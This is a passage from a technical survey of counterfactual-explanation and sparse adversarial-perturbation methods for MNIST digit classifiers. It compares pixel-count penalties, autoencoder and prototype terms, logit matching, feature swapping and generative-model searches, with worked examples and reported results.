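4. Stop if the classifier outputs the target, or if the edit has reached 14.5% of the pixels. Otherwise, recompute the gradients and repeat.

The search uses pairs because few single pixels pass the test in the second step. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but also raises the others' total by 0.1, so it fails. Another lowers the others' total by 6 but also lowers the target's score by 0.5, so it fails too. Together they raise the target's score by 4.5 and lower the others' total by 5.9, so the pair passes.

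On a LeNet network, this search reached the target in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts (nine targets for each of 30,000 MNIST images). The successful edits changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784. The search never backtracks, so a pixel filled in early stays filled even if later pixels make it unnecessary, and some of these edits probably change more pixels than they need to.

This version of the search can only add ink, so it has to turn a 9 into a 4 by darkening pixels elsewhere instead of erasing the top of the loop. The hardest targets were 1 and 7, presumably because these digits contain little ink. Papernot and colleagues also tried a version that only removes ink and could in principle open the loop. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

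### The L1 penalty

Another approach is to replace the pixel count with L1, which is much easier to minimise. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's objective and minimise

c × loss + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖²,

where the loss is the same difference between logits and β sets the weight of the L1 term.

L1 produces exact zeros because the penalty falls at the same rate whether a pixel's change is large or small. With β = 0.1, reducing the change by 0.01 always lowers the penalty by 0.001. Squared L2 falls by about 0.02 when the change is reduced from 1 to 0.99, but by only 0.0003 when it is reduced from 0.02 to 0.01. Removing the last traces of a change therefore does little to minimise squared L2.

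To minimise the objective, Chen and colleagues repeatedly take a gradient step on the loss and the squared L2 term, then apply soft-thresholding to every pixel. If a pixel is within β of its original value, this step resets it to that value. Otherwise, it moves the pixel β closer to the original value and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

For example, with β = 0.1, two pixels might both start at 0.2 and move to 0.26 and 0.55 in the gradient step. The first has changed by only 0.06, which is less than β, so it returns to 0.2 and no longer counts as changed. The second has changed by 0.35, so it moves back by β to 0.45.

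That pixel was worth changing, but it has now lost part of its effect on the classifier, and other pixels may have to make up the difference. The L1 term also has a more basic weakness. It favours sparse edits only when some pixels affect the classifier more than others, so that concentrating the change on them lowers the total. In the toy classifier, the haze and the 28 pixels both have an L1 size of 28, so the squared L2 term decides between them and the search returns the haze.

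### A smooth pixel count

Cinà and colleagues stay closer to the real count. Their method, σ-zero, replaces it with a sum in which a pixel that changes by δ contributes

δ² / (δ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

Under this measure, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. For the toy classifier, the haze scores about 439 and the 28 pixels score 28, so the measure does separate them. It also has a gradient everywhere.

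The smooth count gives almost no weight to very small changes, so minimising it alone leaves many of them. When Cinà and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, the search with only the smooth count changed every pixel slightly. After each step, they therefore reset any pixel whose change is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3 and rises a little whenever the classifier gives a wrong answer, so that more pixels are reset. It falls whenever the classifier is still right, so that more pixels can change. The algorithm keeps the successful edit that changes the fewest pixels.

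Cinà and colleagues ran the method on the full MNIST test set with two convolutional networks. The median edit changed 16 pixels on one network and 9 on the other. The median was 49 and 48 for Chen and colleagues' L1 method, and 469 and 463 for SparseFool, another L1 method. The closest competitor, which minimises L0 by moving along the decision boundary, had a median of 18 on both networks.

σ-zero would not necessarily halve the greedy search's 32 pixels in a direct comparison, because the two tests differed. σ-zero could stop at any wrong digit, while Papernot and colleagues fixed the target digit in advance. The networks also differed, and Cinà and colleagues used two trained to resist small L2 and L-infinity edits. Large changes to a few pixels can evidently still change the answer of networks trained this way.

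### Combining sparsity with plausibility

All of these methods come from research on attacks, where nobody needs the result to look like a new digit. Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *S-CFE*, use similar tools to produce explanations. Their objective, in the notation of the earlier sections, is to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + γ × loss(x′, t) − τ × q(x′, t) + β × S(x′ − x),

with every pixel in its allowed range. The loss is again the difference between logits, q is an estimate of how typical the image is of the target class, and S is a penalty on the number of changed pixels or a stand-in for it. The weights γ, τ and β balance the terms.

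The function q can be any measure of plausibility that has a gradient. Sadiku and colleagues propose three:

- A kernel density estimate places a bell-shaped bump on each correctly classified training image of the target class and adds up their heights at x′.
- A Gaussian mixture describes the target class with a set of broader bell-shaped clusters.
- A nearest-neighbour term averages a few real images of the target class that lie close to the original, giving more weight to those in crowded regions, and penalises the distance from x′ to that average.

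The first three terms of the objective are smooth, so the algorithm takes a gradient step on them together. It then takes a proximal step, which finds the image that best balances closeness to the gradient step's result against the sparsity penalty, while keeping pixels within their limits. With L1 as the penalty, this amounts to soft-thresholding. To speed up the search, the algorithm starts each new gradient step slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of the last update.

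For their main experiments, Sadiku and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit of m changed pixels. The proximal step then has an exact solution. For each pixel, the algorithm computes how much closer the image would get to the result of the gradient step if that pixel changed as far as the range allows. It keeps the changes to the m pixels with the largest gains and resets the rest.

Suppose that m = 1 and that the gradient step moves one pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 and another from 0.2 to 0.6. The first pixel can only go up to 1, which reduces the squared distance from 0.36 to 0.25, a gain of 0.11. The second can reach 0.6, which reduces the squared distance from 0.16 to zero, a gain of 0.16. The algorithm therefore changes the second pixel and resets the first to 0.9. Unlike soft-thresholding, it does not shrink the change it keeps.

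The plausibility term affects this choice through the gradient step. If real 4s are usually blank where this 9 has the top of its loop, it makes the proposed changes there larger, so those pixels are more likely to be among the m whose changes are kept.

Sadiku and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 9 that has to become a 4. With the sparsity constraint alone, the results resemble adversarial examples. With the plausibility term alone, the paper calls them "unrealistic". With both, changing a few pixels turns the 9 into something like a real 4. A plausibility term can produce a blurred image if it rewards closeness to an average of several 4s, because averaging 4s with different slants gives a blur. The figure illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, since it shows only one digit.

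The method was tested on 1,000 MNIST test images with a convolutional network. The table shows the results for two of the plausibility terms. The last column is the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around an image with the density around its nearest neighbours. Values near 1 are typical of real data, and Sadiku and colleagues treat images with values above 1.5 as outliers.

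| Plausibility term | Sparsity rule | Pixels changed | Validity | Outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Limit of 25 pixels | 25 | 99.1% | 1.21 |
| Gaussian mixture | Sum of square roots of changes | 77 | 98.4% | 1.34 |
| Gaussian mixture | L1 | 115 | 99.3% | 1.47 |
| Nearest neighbours | Limit of 25 pixels | 25 | 99.8% | 1.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | Sum of square roots of changes | 81 | 99.9% | 1.20 |
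| Nearest neighbours | L1 (an earlier method, DCFE) | 118 | 99.3% | 1.32 |

With the same plausibility term, replacing L1 with a hard limit of 25 changed pixels cuts the number of changed pixels by more than three quarters and barely reduces validity. The experimenters chose that limit, so the result does not show how few pixels would have been enough.

The outlier factors are harder to interpret because Sadiku and colleagues' definition allows an image's neighbours to come from the whole dataset. A 9 with 25 altered pixels may therefore get a good score because it still resembles other 9s. The paper also reports an average L2 size of 6.74 for the 25-pixel edits with the mixture term. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing 25 pixels cannot produce an L2 size above 5, so this number must be a squared distance or use another scale. It is therefore not comparable with the sizes in the previous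 section.

### What a pixel count leaves out

The number of changed pixels depends on what counts as a change. *FCx* (2026) counts a feature as changed if its value differs at all from the original, while *GradCFA* (2026) counts it only if the difference reaches a threshold set by the user. The toy classifier's haze changes 784 pixels by the *FCx* rule but none by the *GradCFA* rule with a threshold of 0.05, even though the haze changes the classifier's answer.

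The choice of threshold matters most for methods that rebuild the whole image with a decoder, since a rebuilt pixel will rarely match the original exactly. Methods such as σ-zero and the hard-limit version of S-CFE leave unedited pixels at exactly their original values, so a small threshold makes little difference to them. A comparison of the two kinds of method therefore needs a stated threshold, and preferably results for several.

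As *NICE* (2021) points out, a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 are equally sparse changes for a loan applicant. For digits, it matters more that counting changed pixels ignores where they are. A limit of 25 pixels would be enough to open the loop of many 9s, since a gap 8 pixels long in a stroke 3 pixels thick takes 24, but it would also allow 25 separate specks.

Adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels helps distinguish specks from strokes. On a blank background, 28 separate black pixels add 112 to this sum, because each one contrasts with four neighbours. The same 28 pixels arranged as a stroke 14 long and 2 thick add only 32. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum was always higher for their edited digits than for unedited ones, as expected if the edits were specks. Participants still named the original digit correctly about 90% of the time with up to 14.29%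 of the pixels changed, more than three times the average edit, compared with 95% for unaltered images.

When Papernot and colleagues started their search from a blank image, the pixels it filled in formed recognisable digits, rather than specks, for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. When the search starts from a 9, however, the classifier's output can change to 4 long before the added pixels form a 4. Reducing the number of changed pixels makes this worse, because an edit of 9 or 16 pixels is usually too small to open a loop or add a stroke.

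The usual argument for sparsity is that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Sadiku and colleagues make this claim and cite two papers about generating counterfactuals, while *NICE* says only that it is "often claimed". The claim is reasonable for a loan decision, because the applicant has to read the changed values one by one, and two are easier to take in than seven. But people don't read a digit one pixel at a time. They see a gap of 24 pixels as one change, and 9 scattered specks as nine changes or as dirt on the scan.

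There is little evidence to settle the matter for images. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones taken from the training data. But the task was abstract rather than visual, and the study did not test the number of changed features. A direct test would be to show people edits of the same digit that change equal numbers of pixels, scattered in some edits and joined into strokes in others, and ask what the classifier had relied on. If the joined edits were much easier to understand, the number of separate patches would be a better measure of sparsity for digits than the number of pixels.

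## Keeping the edit close to real digits

Apart from S-CFE, the searches described so far use only a classifier and a measure of change, so they can return a "4" that is really a 9 with specks on it. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed several methods that use real digits to guide the search. These methods penalise images that a network trained on digits cannot rebuild, move the edit towards real examples of the new class, match the scores that the classifier gives to real digits, or copy pieces of a second image.

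### Missing ink and sufficient ink

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took the L1 search from the previous section and added an autoencoder. Their contrastive explanations method minimises

c × loss + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ × ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²,

where AE(x′) is the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the edited image. The loss is the original class's lead over the best of the other nine digits, so any new class will do.

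The last term relies on an autoencoder trained only on digits, which should return a digit almost unchanged and visibly alter anything else. Suppose it rebuilds the toy classifier's hazy 9 as a clean 9. The error is the haze, which has a squared L2 size of 1. With γ = 100, the value that Dhurandhar and colleagues used, this adds 100 to the objective. The L1 and squared L2 terms for the same haze add only 3.8 when β = 0.1, so the autoencoder term strongly pushes the search toward other edits.

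Dhurandhar and colleagues also restrict the search to adding ink. They call the result a pertinent negative, a term they borrow from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills suggests flu. Similarly, one of their 3s is a 3 partly because it lacks a short horizontal line at the top that would have made the classifier label it a 5, and one of their 4s lacks the line that would have made it a 9.

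A second search finds a pertinent positive, the smallest part of the original's ink that the classifier still assigns to the original class when the rest of the image is blank. The objective has the same four terms, but δ is now the ink that remains, and the loss penalises any other digit that scores higher than the original class. A pertinent positive is not a counterfactual, because the class stays the same.

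Because of this split, a pertinent negative can explain why a 4 is not a 9, since the search can add ink to close the top, but not why a 9 is not a 4, since that edit requires removing ink. The stroke that closes the top of the 9 could appear only in the pertinent positive, which does not show what the digit would become if that stroke were removed.

Every pertinent negative in the MNIST experiment changed the classifier's answer, and every pertinent positive preserved it. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran both searches with and without the autoencoder and found the results easier to interpret with it. For example, the line that turns a 4 into a 9 became more pronounced. For one image of a 2, the pertinent positive grew from a small part of the tail to a thicker tail and more of the curve.

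But the smaller part of the tail had already been enough for the classifier. The autoencoder made the explanation more legible by including ink that was not needed for the same level of confidence. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the reader wants to see a recognisable stroke or the least ink that is enough for the classification. The evidence that the digits became clearer is also informal. Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge explanations only for a table of invoices, not for digits.

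### Why the autoencoder penalty is too weak

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show that an edit can satisfy this penalty without looking like its new class. They started from a 5 and ran a search with the same four terms, but also allowed it to remove ink. The classifier labelled the result a 3, but it still looked like a 5 to a person.

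To check this impression, they passed the edited image through three autoencoders. The one trained only on 5s reconstructed it better than the one trained only on 3s, and the one trained on all ten digits turned it into a clear 5. The penalty had used an autoencoder trained on all ten digits. Its low error means that the image resembles some digit, which is already true of the original 5. An edit can therefore keep the penalty low while leaving most of the 5 unchanged.

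Van Looveren and Klaise then added a term that moves the edit towards real examples of another class. With this term, the 5 became a 6 instead of a 3. The edit involved more changes than before, but the resulting shape was much more convincing. The comparison is slightly unfair because the targets differ. Closing the lower curve of a 5 is enough to make a 6, while making a 3 requires moving part of a stroke from one side to the other.

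A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the image resembles a digit. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from all its training data. Such a network projects its input onto a flat surface that is fitted to the data but extends well beyond it, and leaves every point on that surface unchanged.

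Pixel values cannot go far out of range, so for digits, the images that lie between real examples matter more than those far from any example. If a linear autoencoder rebuilds a 4 and a 7 perfectly, it also perfectly rebuilds their average, which shows both digits at half strength. The reconstruction penalty for this image is therefore zero, even though nobody would write it.

The autoencoders used on MNIST are not linear, so this proof does not cover them. Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in non-linear networks, including ones with very short codes. The two MNIST autoencoders described here have long codes, compressing 784 pixels to a 14 by 14 grid of 196 numbers, which probably leaves room to copy many images that are not digits.

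Researchers who use autoencoders to detect unusual data still report that the networks sometimes reconstruct such data well. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls this outlier reconstruction and proposes a different training method. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers detectors for reinforcement learning, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. A counterfactual search is a harder test than either of these uses because it changes the image specifically to reduce the error. If some strange images are rebuilt well by the autoencoder and labeled a 4 by the classifier, the search may well find one.

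### Moving towards a prototype

The full objective of Van Looveren and Klaise has five terms:

c × class loss + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ × ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² + θ × ‖ENC(x′) − prototype‖².

The class loss is again the original class's lead over the best alternative, but measured in probabilities instead of logits. The next two terms limit the size of the edit, and the fourth is the autoencoder penalty. In the fifth term, ENC(x′) is the autoencoder's encoding of the edited image, and the prototype is a point in the same latent space.

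The method chooses the prototype before the search begins:

1. Run the classifier on a sample of training images and group them by the class it assigns.
2. Encode the original and every image in the sample.
3. In each class other than the original's, find the K images whose codes are closest to the original's code, and average those K codes. This average is the prototype for that class.
4. Keep the prototype that is closest to the original's code. Its class becomes the one the search moves towards.

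Suppose each code had only two numbers and the original 9 had the code (0, 0). The nearest 4s might have an average code of (0.3, 0.1), and the nearest 7s an average of (0.2, 0.3). Their squared distances from the 9 are 0.10 and 0.13, so the search moves towards the average of the 4s. With θ = 200, the prototype term starts at 20 and falls to 5 when the code is halfway to that average. The autoencoder penalty is already low at the original and does not steer the search towards a 4.

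Using nearby examples also keeps the edit fairly small. The 4s nearest to a right-slanting 9 tend to slant right too, so the search is less likely to straighten the digit. This benefit shrinks as K grows. Van Looveren and Klaise used a K of 5 in their main experiment, but also tried 2, 20 and every image in the class. Their plausibility scores improved at first as K rose, then worsened when the prototype averaged the whole class.

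They suggest that the very nearest examples lie close to the boundary with the original class, so including a few more makes the prototype more typical. But an average over the whole class also includes examples close to other digits. It moves the edit towards an average 4, with a slant and stroke width that have nothing to do with the difference between this 9 and a 4. The average may not even correspond to a possible digit. The code is a grid that keeps the rough layout of the image, so averaging strokes in different positions can blur them, much as averaging the images would.

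When there is no encoder, Van Looveren and Klaise use a single real example as the prototype, the k-th nearest in its class, and measure distance directly between examples. On a table of breast tumour measurements, this version cut the search time by 87%.

The nearest-neighbour term in S-CFE (2025) applies the same idea to pixels instead of codes. All of S-CFE's plausibility terms refer to the target class, so they avoid the weakness that let the 5 pass as a 3.

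### Searching without 1,568 calls per step

A prototype also means the search takes much less computation when the classifier is a black box, where a researcher can see its outputs but not its internal workings. The researcher then has to estimate the gradient of the class loss from those outputs. This involves raising and lowering each pixel slightly from its original value, recording the output both times, and dividing the difference between the outputs by the difference between the two pixel values. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a single gradient step needs 28 × 28 × 2 = 1,568 calls to the classifier.

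The gradient of the prototype term comes from the encoder, which the researcher can fully access. Van Looveren and Klaise could therefore drop the class loss and call the classifier once per step to check whether the class had changed. Over 100 steps, this reduces the calls from 156,800 to 100. In their test, 100 steps took 54.64 seconds with numerical gradients and 0.53 seconds with the prototype.

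The method also needs calls to label the sample of training images before the search. Labelling all 60,000 MNIST training images would take as many calls as 38 numerical gradient steps, but the labels can be reused for every later edit.

Dropping the class loss makes the edit less faithful to the classifier. The classifier still labels the sample and determines which edited images count as valid, but it doesn't influence how the search changes the pixels. If two classifiers gave the same labels to the original and the sample, the search would follow the same path for both, and their counterfactuals could differ only in which step on that path the search returned. Such an edit shows where the classifier's answer changes on the way from a 9 to some real 4s, but it is poor evidence about which features of a 4 the classifier has learned.

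### What each term contributes

Van Looveren and Klaise ran six versions of the objective on MNIST to separate the effects of its terms. All six included the L1 and squared L2 terms. For each version, they took 50 test images of each digit and ran each search with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals.

The last column of the table is IM1, a plausibility score. It is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the new class, divided by the error of one trained on the original class. Lower values are better.

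| Other terms in the objective | Time (seconds) | Gradient steps | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Class loss and autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Class loss and prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Class loss, autoencoder and prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder and prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 |

Adding the prototype to the class loss cut the search time by 77% and improved the score about twice as much as adding the autoencoder did. In the paper's images of an edited 2, both versions without a prototype left something close to a 2, while all four versions with one produced a clear 0. The version with the class loss alone made the sparsest edits, as expected, since it had only that loss to balance against the size of the edit.

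All six averages are above 1, so even the best version produced images that the autoencoder for the original class tended to rebuild slightly better. The classifier has no influence on how the pixels change in the version with the best score, so a good score on this measure doesn't show that an edit reflects the classifier.

The table is less informative about the autoencoder penalty. The scores got slightly worse when Van Looveren and Klaise combined the penalty with the prototype, but they also halved the prototype's weight, from 200 to 100, so either change could be responsible.

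The versions also produced different digits. In a larger batch, 26% of about 5,400 edits made with the class loss alone became 8s. With the autoencoder penalty added, 52% of about 5,400 edits became 8s, and only eight edits became 1s. With the class loss and the prototype, 12% of about 5,200 edits became 8s. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from which digit each edit produced, since some digits are easier to reach or rebuild than others.

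### Redrawing the digit in blocks

Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, use real digits without training a second network. They compared the classifier's logits for 100 unconvincing 0s produced by the contrastive method with its logits for 100 real training images. The classifier read both sets as 0s, but its logits for the other nine digits were generally higher for the edited images.

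Their method therefore tries to reproduce the whole set of logits:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and choose the block where the target's score is most sensitive to change.
2. Adjust the 16 pixels in that block, so that the logits come close to the average logits of 100 real images of the target class.
3. Stop if the target's probability has reached 90%. Otherwise, add the next most sensitive block and adjust again.

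Two further penalties keep the edited image close to the original and discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose that real 4s have an average logit of 12 for the 4, 4 for the 9 and 0 for everything else. An edited 9 with logits of 12 for the 4 and 9 for the 9 already has a 95% probability of being a 4, so an ordinary class loss has little left to correct. Matching the logits would still require the score for the 9 to fall by 5, which gives the search a reason to remove what remains of the 9. (The formula in the paper adds up the ten differences before measuring their size, so an excess for one digit could cancel a shortfall for another. Presumably Jung and colleagues meant to compare each logit separately.)

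Blocks matter because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Jung and colleagues' edits looked worse with blocks of 2 by 2 pixels than with larger blocks. They also looked worse when the search used the larger blocks but raised the target's probability instead of matching logits. Larger blocks and logit matching both seem to help, though the evidence is a small set of example images. In another test, the search started from a black image with no penalty for distance, and the blocks filled in to form recognisable digits.

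In the paper's harder examples, such as 8 to 3 and 7 to 3, the contrastive method and Wachter and colleagues' search produced images that still looked like the original. The block method produced something close to the target, and in a survey of 30 people its images most often looked like the right digit. The contrastive method's loss may not fully explain its failure, since turning an 8 into a 3 means removing ink, which a pertinent negative cannot do.

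Matching logits is still a weak guarantee of realism, because very different images can have the same ten logits. Editing in square blocks can also cut a stroke off at a block's edge, because the search can change all the pixels inside the block and none of those next to it. The smoothness penalty reduces this effect but doesn't rule it out.

### Borrowing pieces of another digit

One way to get realistic pieces is to take them from a real image. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) pair the original with a donor image that the classifier assigns to the target class. They then look for a small number of pieces to copy from the donor into the original.

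The search copies features inside the classifier. Partway through the MNIST network, the image is represented as a 4 × 4 grid of cells, each with 20 numbers that describe one region. The search replaces the 20 numbers in one cell of the original with those from any cell of the donor, then runs the rest of the network on the altered grid. The first step has 16 × 16 = 256 possible swaps. The search keeps the one that most increases the target class's probability and repeats the process on the remaining cells until the predicted class changes.

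On MNIST, the search took an average of 2.67 swaps when targets and donors were chosen at random. In one example, a vertical stroke from the left side of a 4 replaced blank background in the original, and the combined image looked like a 4. In another, the flat top of a 5 replaced the upper curve of a 3. Like the other greedy searches, this one may miss a smaller edit.

The search uses no autoencoder and chooses every swap by the classifier's own output, so Goyal and colleagues describe the explanation as faithful by design. That is fair for the features, but a person has to look at pixels. The researchers made the paper's combined images as illustrations, by pasting the donor's matching patch over the original. The network never had to classify these images to produce the average of 2.67. Neighbouring cells also describe overlapping regions, so pasting a patch changes more than the one cell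 the search replaced. There may be no image whose features match the altered grid.

Pasting in a realistic patch can also produce an unrealistic image, because a stroke from the donor can be thicker than the one it joins or meet it at the wrong angle. The problem is easier to see in the bird photographs that Goyal and colleagues also used. One swap replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, and another combined two birds in different poses.

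In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) developed the idea further for photographs of birds and dogs. They added a second network that estimates whether two cells show the same body part, and let the search take cells from several donors. On one set of bird photographs, the share of swaps that exchanged matching parts rose from 8.3% to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9.

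Asking for matching parts with a single donor raised the average edit to 6.8 swaps, because the search often had to pass over the most effective cell. Adding donors lowered the average by more than this increase, because the search had more matching cells to choose from. Even with both changes, nearly two thirds of the swaps did not join matching parts.

Because digits are centred in their images, a rule that allowed swaps only between nearby positions might serve the same purpose as matching parts such as beaks or wings, which digits lack. It would prevent a stroke from the bottom of one digit being placed at the top of another. It would not make the strokes meet, because that requires redrawing the ink on both sides of the join.

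## Editing digits through a generative model

A decoder can make two strokes meet because it draws the whole image from a short code. Methods that edit the code instead of the pixels work in three steps:

1. Encode the original digit as a code z.
2. Change z a little at a time until the classifier gives the decoded image the target label.
3. Return the decoded image.

The search is limited to images that the decoder can generate. If the decoder has learned to generate little besides pen strokes, it cannot produce the toy classifier's haze, so the search has to change the strokes. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) proposes plain gradient descent on an autoencoder's code as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

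### REVISE

The best-known version is REVISE, from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. It looks for the code z that minimises

loss(f(G(z)), t) + λ × d(x, G(z)),

where G is the decoder and d measures the distance between the original and the decoded image. The search starts from the original's code and stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. This is the loss of Wachter and colleagues with G(z) in place of the edited image, so the search varies a few dozen numbers instead of 784 pixels.

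The decoder usually comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's encoder gives a range of likely codes for each image rather than a single code, and training pushes these ranges towards one bell-shaped cloud around zero. This leaves fewer gaps between the codes of real digits, so a small step from one of these codes usually leads to another that decodes to a digit-like image.

A decoder learns which combinations of values are typical, but not which are impossible. Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit records, not digits, and acknowledge that one suggested record contradicts itself: its most recent bill was about 2,060, but its largest bill of the past six months was about 1,549.

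REVISE also depends heavily on the quality of its decoder. Altmeyer and colleagues got an invalid 4 when they used a weaker VAE. The classifier could recognise 4s well, so probably either the decoder could not produce an image that the classifier would classify as a 4, or the search could not find one. They recommend using this kind of search "with care". The demonstration covers one digit, so it does not show how often a weak decoder causes a failure.

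Even a good decoder changes the image before the search begins. If it blurs the edges of the strokes, the difference between the original 9 and the edited 4 includes that blur as well as the opened loop. Comparing the edited 4 with the decoder's reconstruction of the 9 removes most of the blur from the difference, but the classifier may not give the reconstruction the same label as the original.

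### Min-Edit and PIECE

Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, use a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator learns to produce digits that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. A GAN has no encoder, so they first search for a code whose image matches the original in both its pixels and its classifier features, which are the values in the classifier's last layer before the logits.

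The simplest method, Min-Edit, changes this code by gradient descent to bring the classifier's output closer to the target class, and stops when the label changes. It has no distance term, so the edit stays small only because the search starts at the original and stops early. A second method, C-Min-Edit, adds a penalty on the distance between the features of the edited image and those of the original.

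In one example, the classifier misread an 8 as a 3, and Min-Edit corrected the label with changes that Kenny and Keane describe as undetectable to people. Searching through a generator can therefore still produce faint edits. The generator can adjust a stroke slightly, which may be enough to move an image across a nearby decision boundary.

Their main method, PIECE, looks for features of the original that would be unusual in the target class. To turn a 9 into a 4, it collects all the training images that the classifier labels as 4s and records how each feature behaves in them. Features in this layer are either zero or positive, so the record has two parts: how often the feature is above zero, and how its positive values are distributed. A feature of the 9 counts as unusual in any of these cases:

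- It is zero, but fewer than 5% of the 4s have a zero there.
- It is positive, but fewer than 5% of the 4s have a positive value there.
- It is positive, but fewer than 5% of the 4s have a positive value that low.
- It is positive, but fewer than 5% of the 4s have a value that high.

PIECE then replaces an unusual value with the average positive value for 4s, but only if the feature's weight in the classifier suggests that this should raise the score for 4. Suppose a feature is zero for the 9 but positive for 98% of 4s, with an average positive value of 3. Zero is therefore unusual for a 4. If the feature's weight for 4 is positive, PIECE raises the value to 3. If the weight is negative, PIECE leaves the value at zero, because raising it would lower the score for 4.

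Finally, PIECE searches for a code whose generated image produces the new features. For the misread 8, this visibly changed the pen stroke. Kenny and Keane's plausibility measures also favour PIECE over Min-Edit, though whether those measures are valid is a separate question.

To make a counterfactual, PIECE changes every unusual feature that counts against the target class rather than searching for the smallest edit, even if changing half of them would have been enough. Kenny and Keane stop early to make a different kind of explanation, the semi-factual, which changes the image as far as possible without changing its label. One of their semi-factuals is a 9 with a very open loop that the classifier still labels a 9. Someone who had seen only a counterfactual with an erased loop might have guessed that any gap in the loop would produce a 4.

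### Networks that run in both directions

An invertible network avoids the blur. Each of its layers has an exact inverse, so the same network both encodes and decodes, and an unchanged code returns the original image pixel for pixel. The code must therefore be as long as the image, which is 784 numbers for a digit.

With some invertible networks, no search is necessary. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) passes the image through the network once to get its code, adjusts the code with a formula, and passes it back once to draw the edited image. *CeFlow* (2023), which applies a similar idea to tabular data, shows how such a formula can work. If the codes of every class form clusters of the same shape and spread, the most likely class is the one with the nearest average code. Adding a multiple of the difference between two classes' average codes to an image's code then moves the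 image to the boundary between those classes.

For example, suppose each code had two numbers, with 9s averaging (0, 0) and 4s averaging (4, 0). The boundary lies where the first number is 2. Adding a quarter of the difference between the averages moves a 9 with the code (1, 2) to the boundary, at (2, 2). The second number doesn't change, so any aspect of handwriting it represents should stay the same.

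Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2023) instead run a gradient search on the code of an invertible network. They call the results diffeomorphic counterfactuals, because a diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. A code of 784 numbers can represent any image, including the haze, so it is not obvious why this search should avoid faint edits.

This happens because some changes to the code alter the image much more than others. Suppose that a unit change in one direction opens the loop and changes the image by an L2 distance of 2, while a unit change in another direction adds haze and changes the image by only 0.01. Gradient descent multiplies by these sizes twice, once when computing the classifier's gradient with respect to the code and again when the network turns the new code into an image. This multiplies the loop's share of the edit by 4 and the haze's by 0.0001. Even if the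 classifier responded 100 times more strongly to the haze, the loop would change 400 times as much as the haze.

*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves a general form of this result. For a small step size, a gradient step on the code has nearly the same effect as one along the surface formed by the data. The result assumes the network has learned that surface correctly, and it makes faint edits unlikely but not impossible.

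*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. An invertible network reshapes one continuous cloud of codes without splitting it or opening holes in it, so it has trouble representing data with holes or separate groups. In a three-dimensional test, the network represented a hole in the data poorly, and the search could take paths through it. If 9s and 4s form separate groups, a search between them may pass through images that are neither. The paper proposes a measure of distance that counts such paths as longer.

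### Training a network to make the edit

REVISE and PIECE run a new search for every image. Other methods train a network in advance to output the counterfactual directly. *DA-DGCEx* (Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti, 2021) trains such a network on MNIST, pairing each training image with all nine other digits as targets. The loss penalises distance from the original, the wrong label, and high reconstruction error in a separate autoencoder. The last term is the autoencoder penalty from the previous section, so it has the same weakness.

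That training needs the classifier's gradients, but the method of Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, needs only the classifier's predictions. One network, the actor, changes the code of an image. The actor receives a reward of 1 if the classifier gives the decoded image the target label, and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. The critic has gradients even when the classifier does not, so they can be used to train the actor. Samoilescu and colleagues designed the method mainly for tabular data but say it extends to images.

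### Flow matching

Both of those networks learn mainly from the classifier's response to the edits they produce, whereas flow matching trains a network on examples of the required change.

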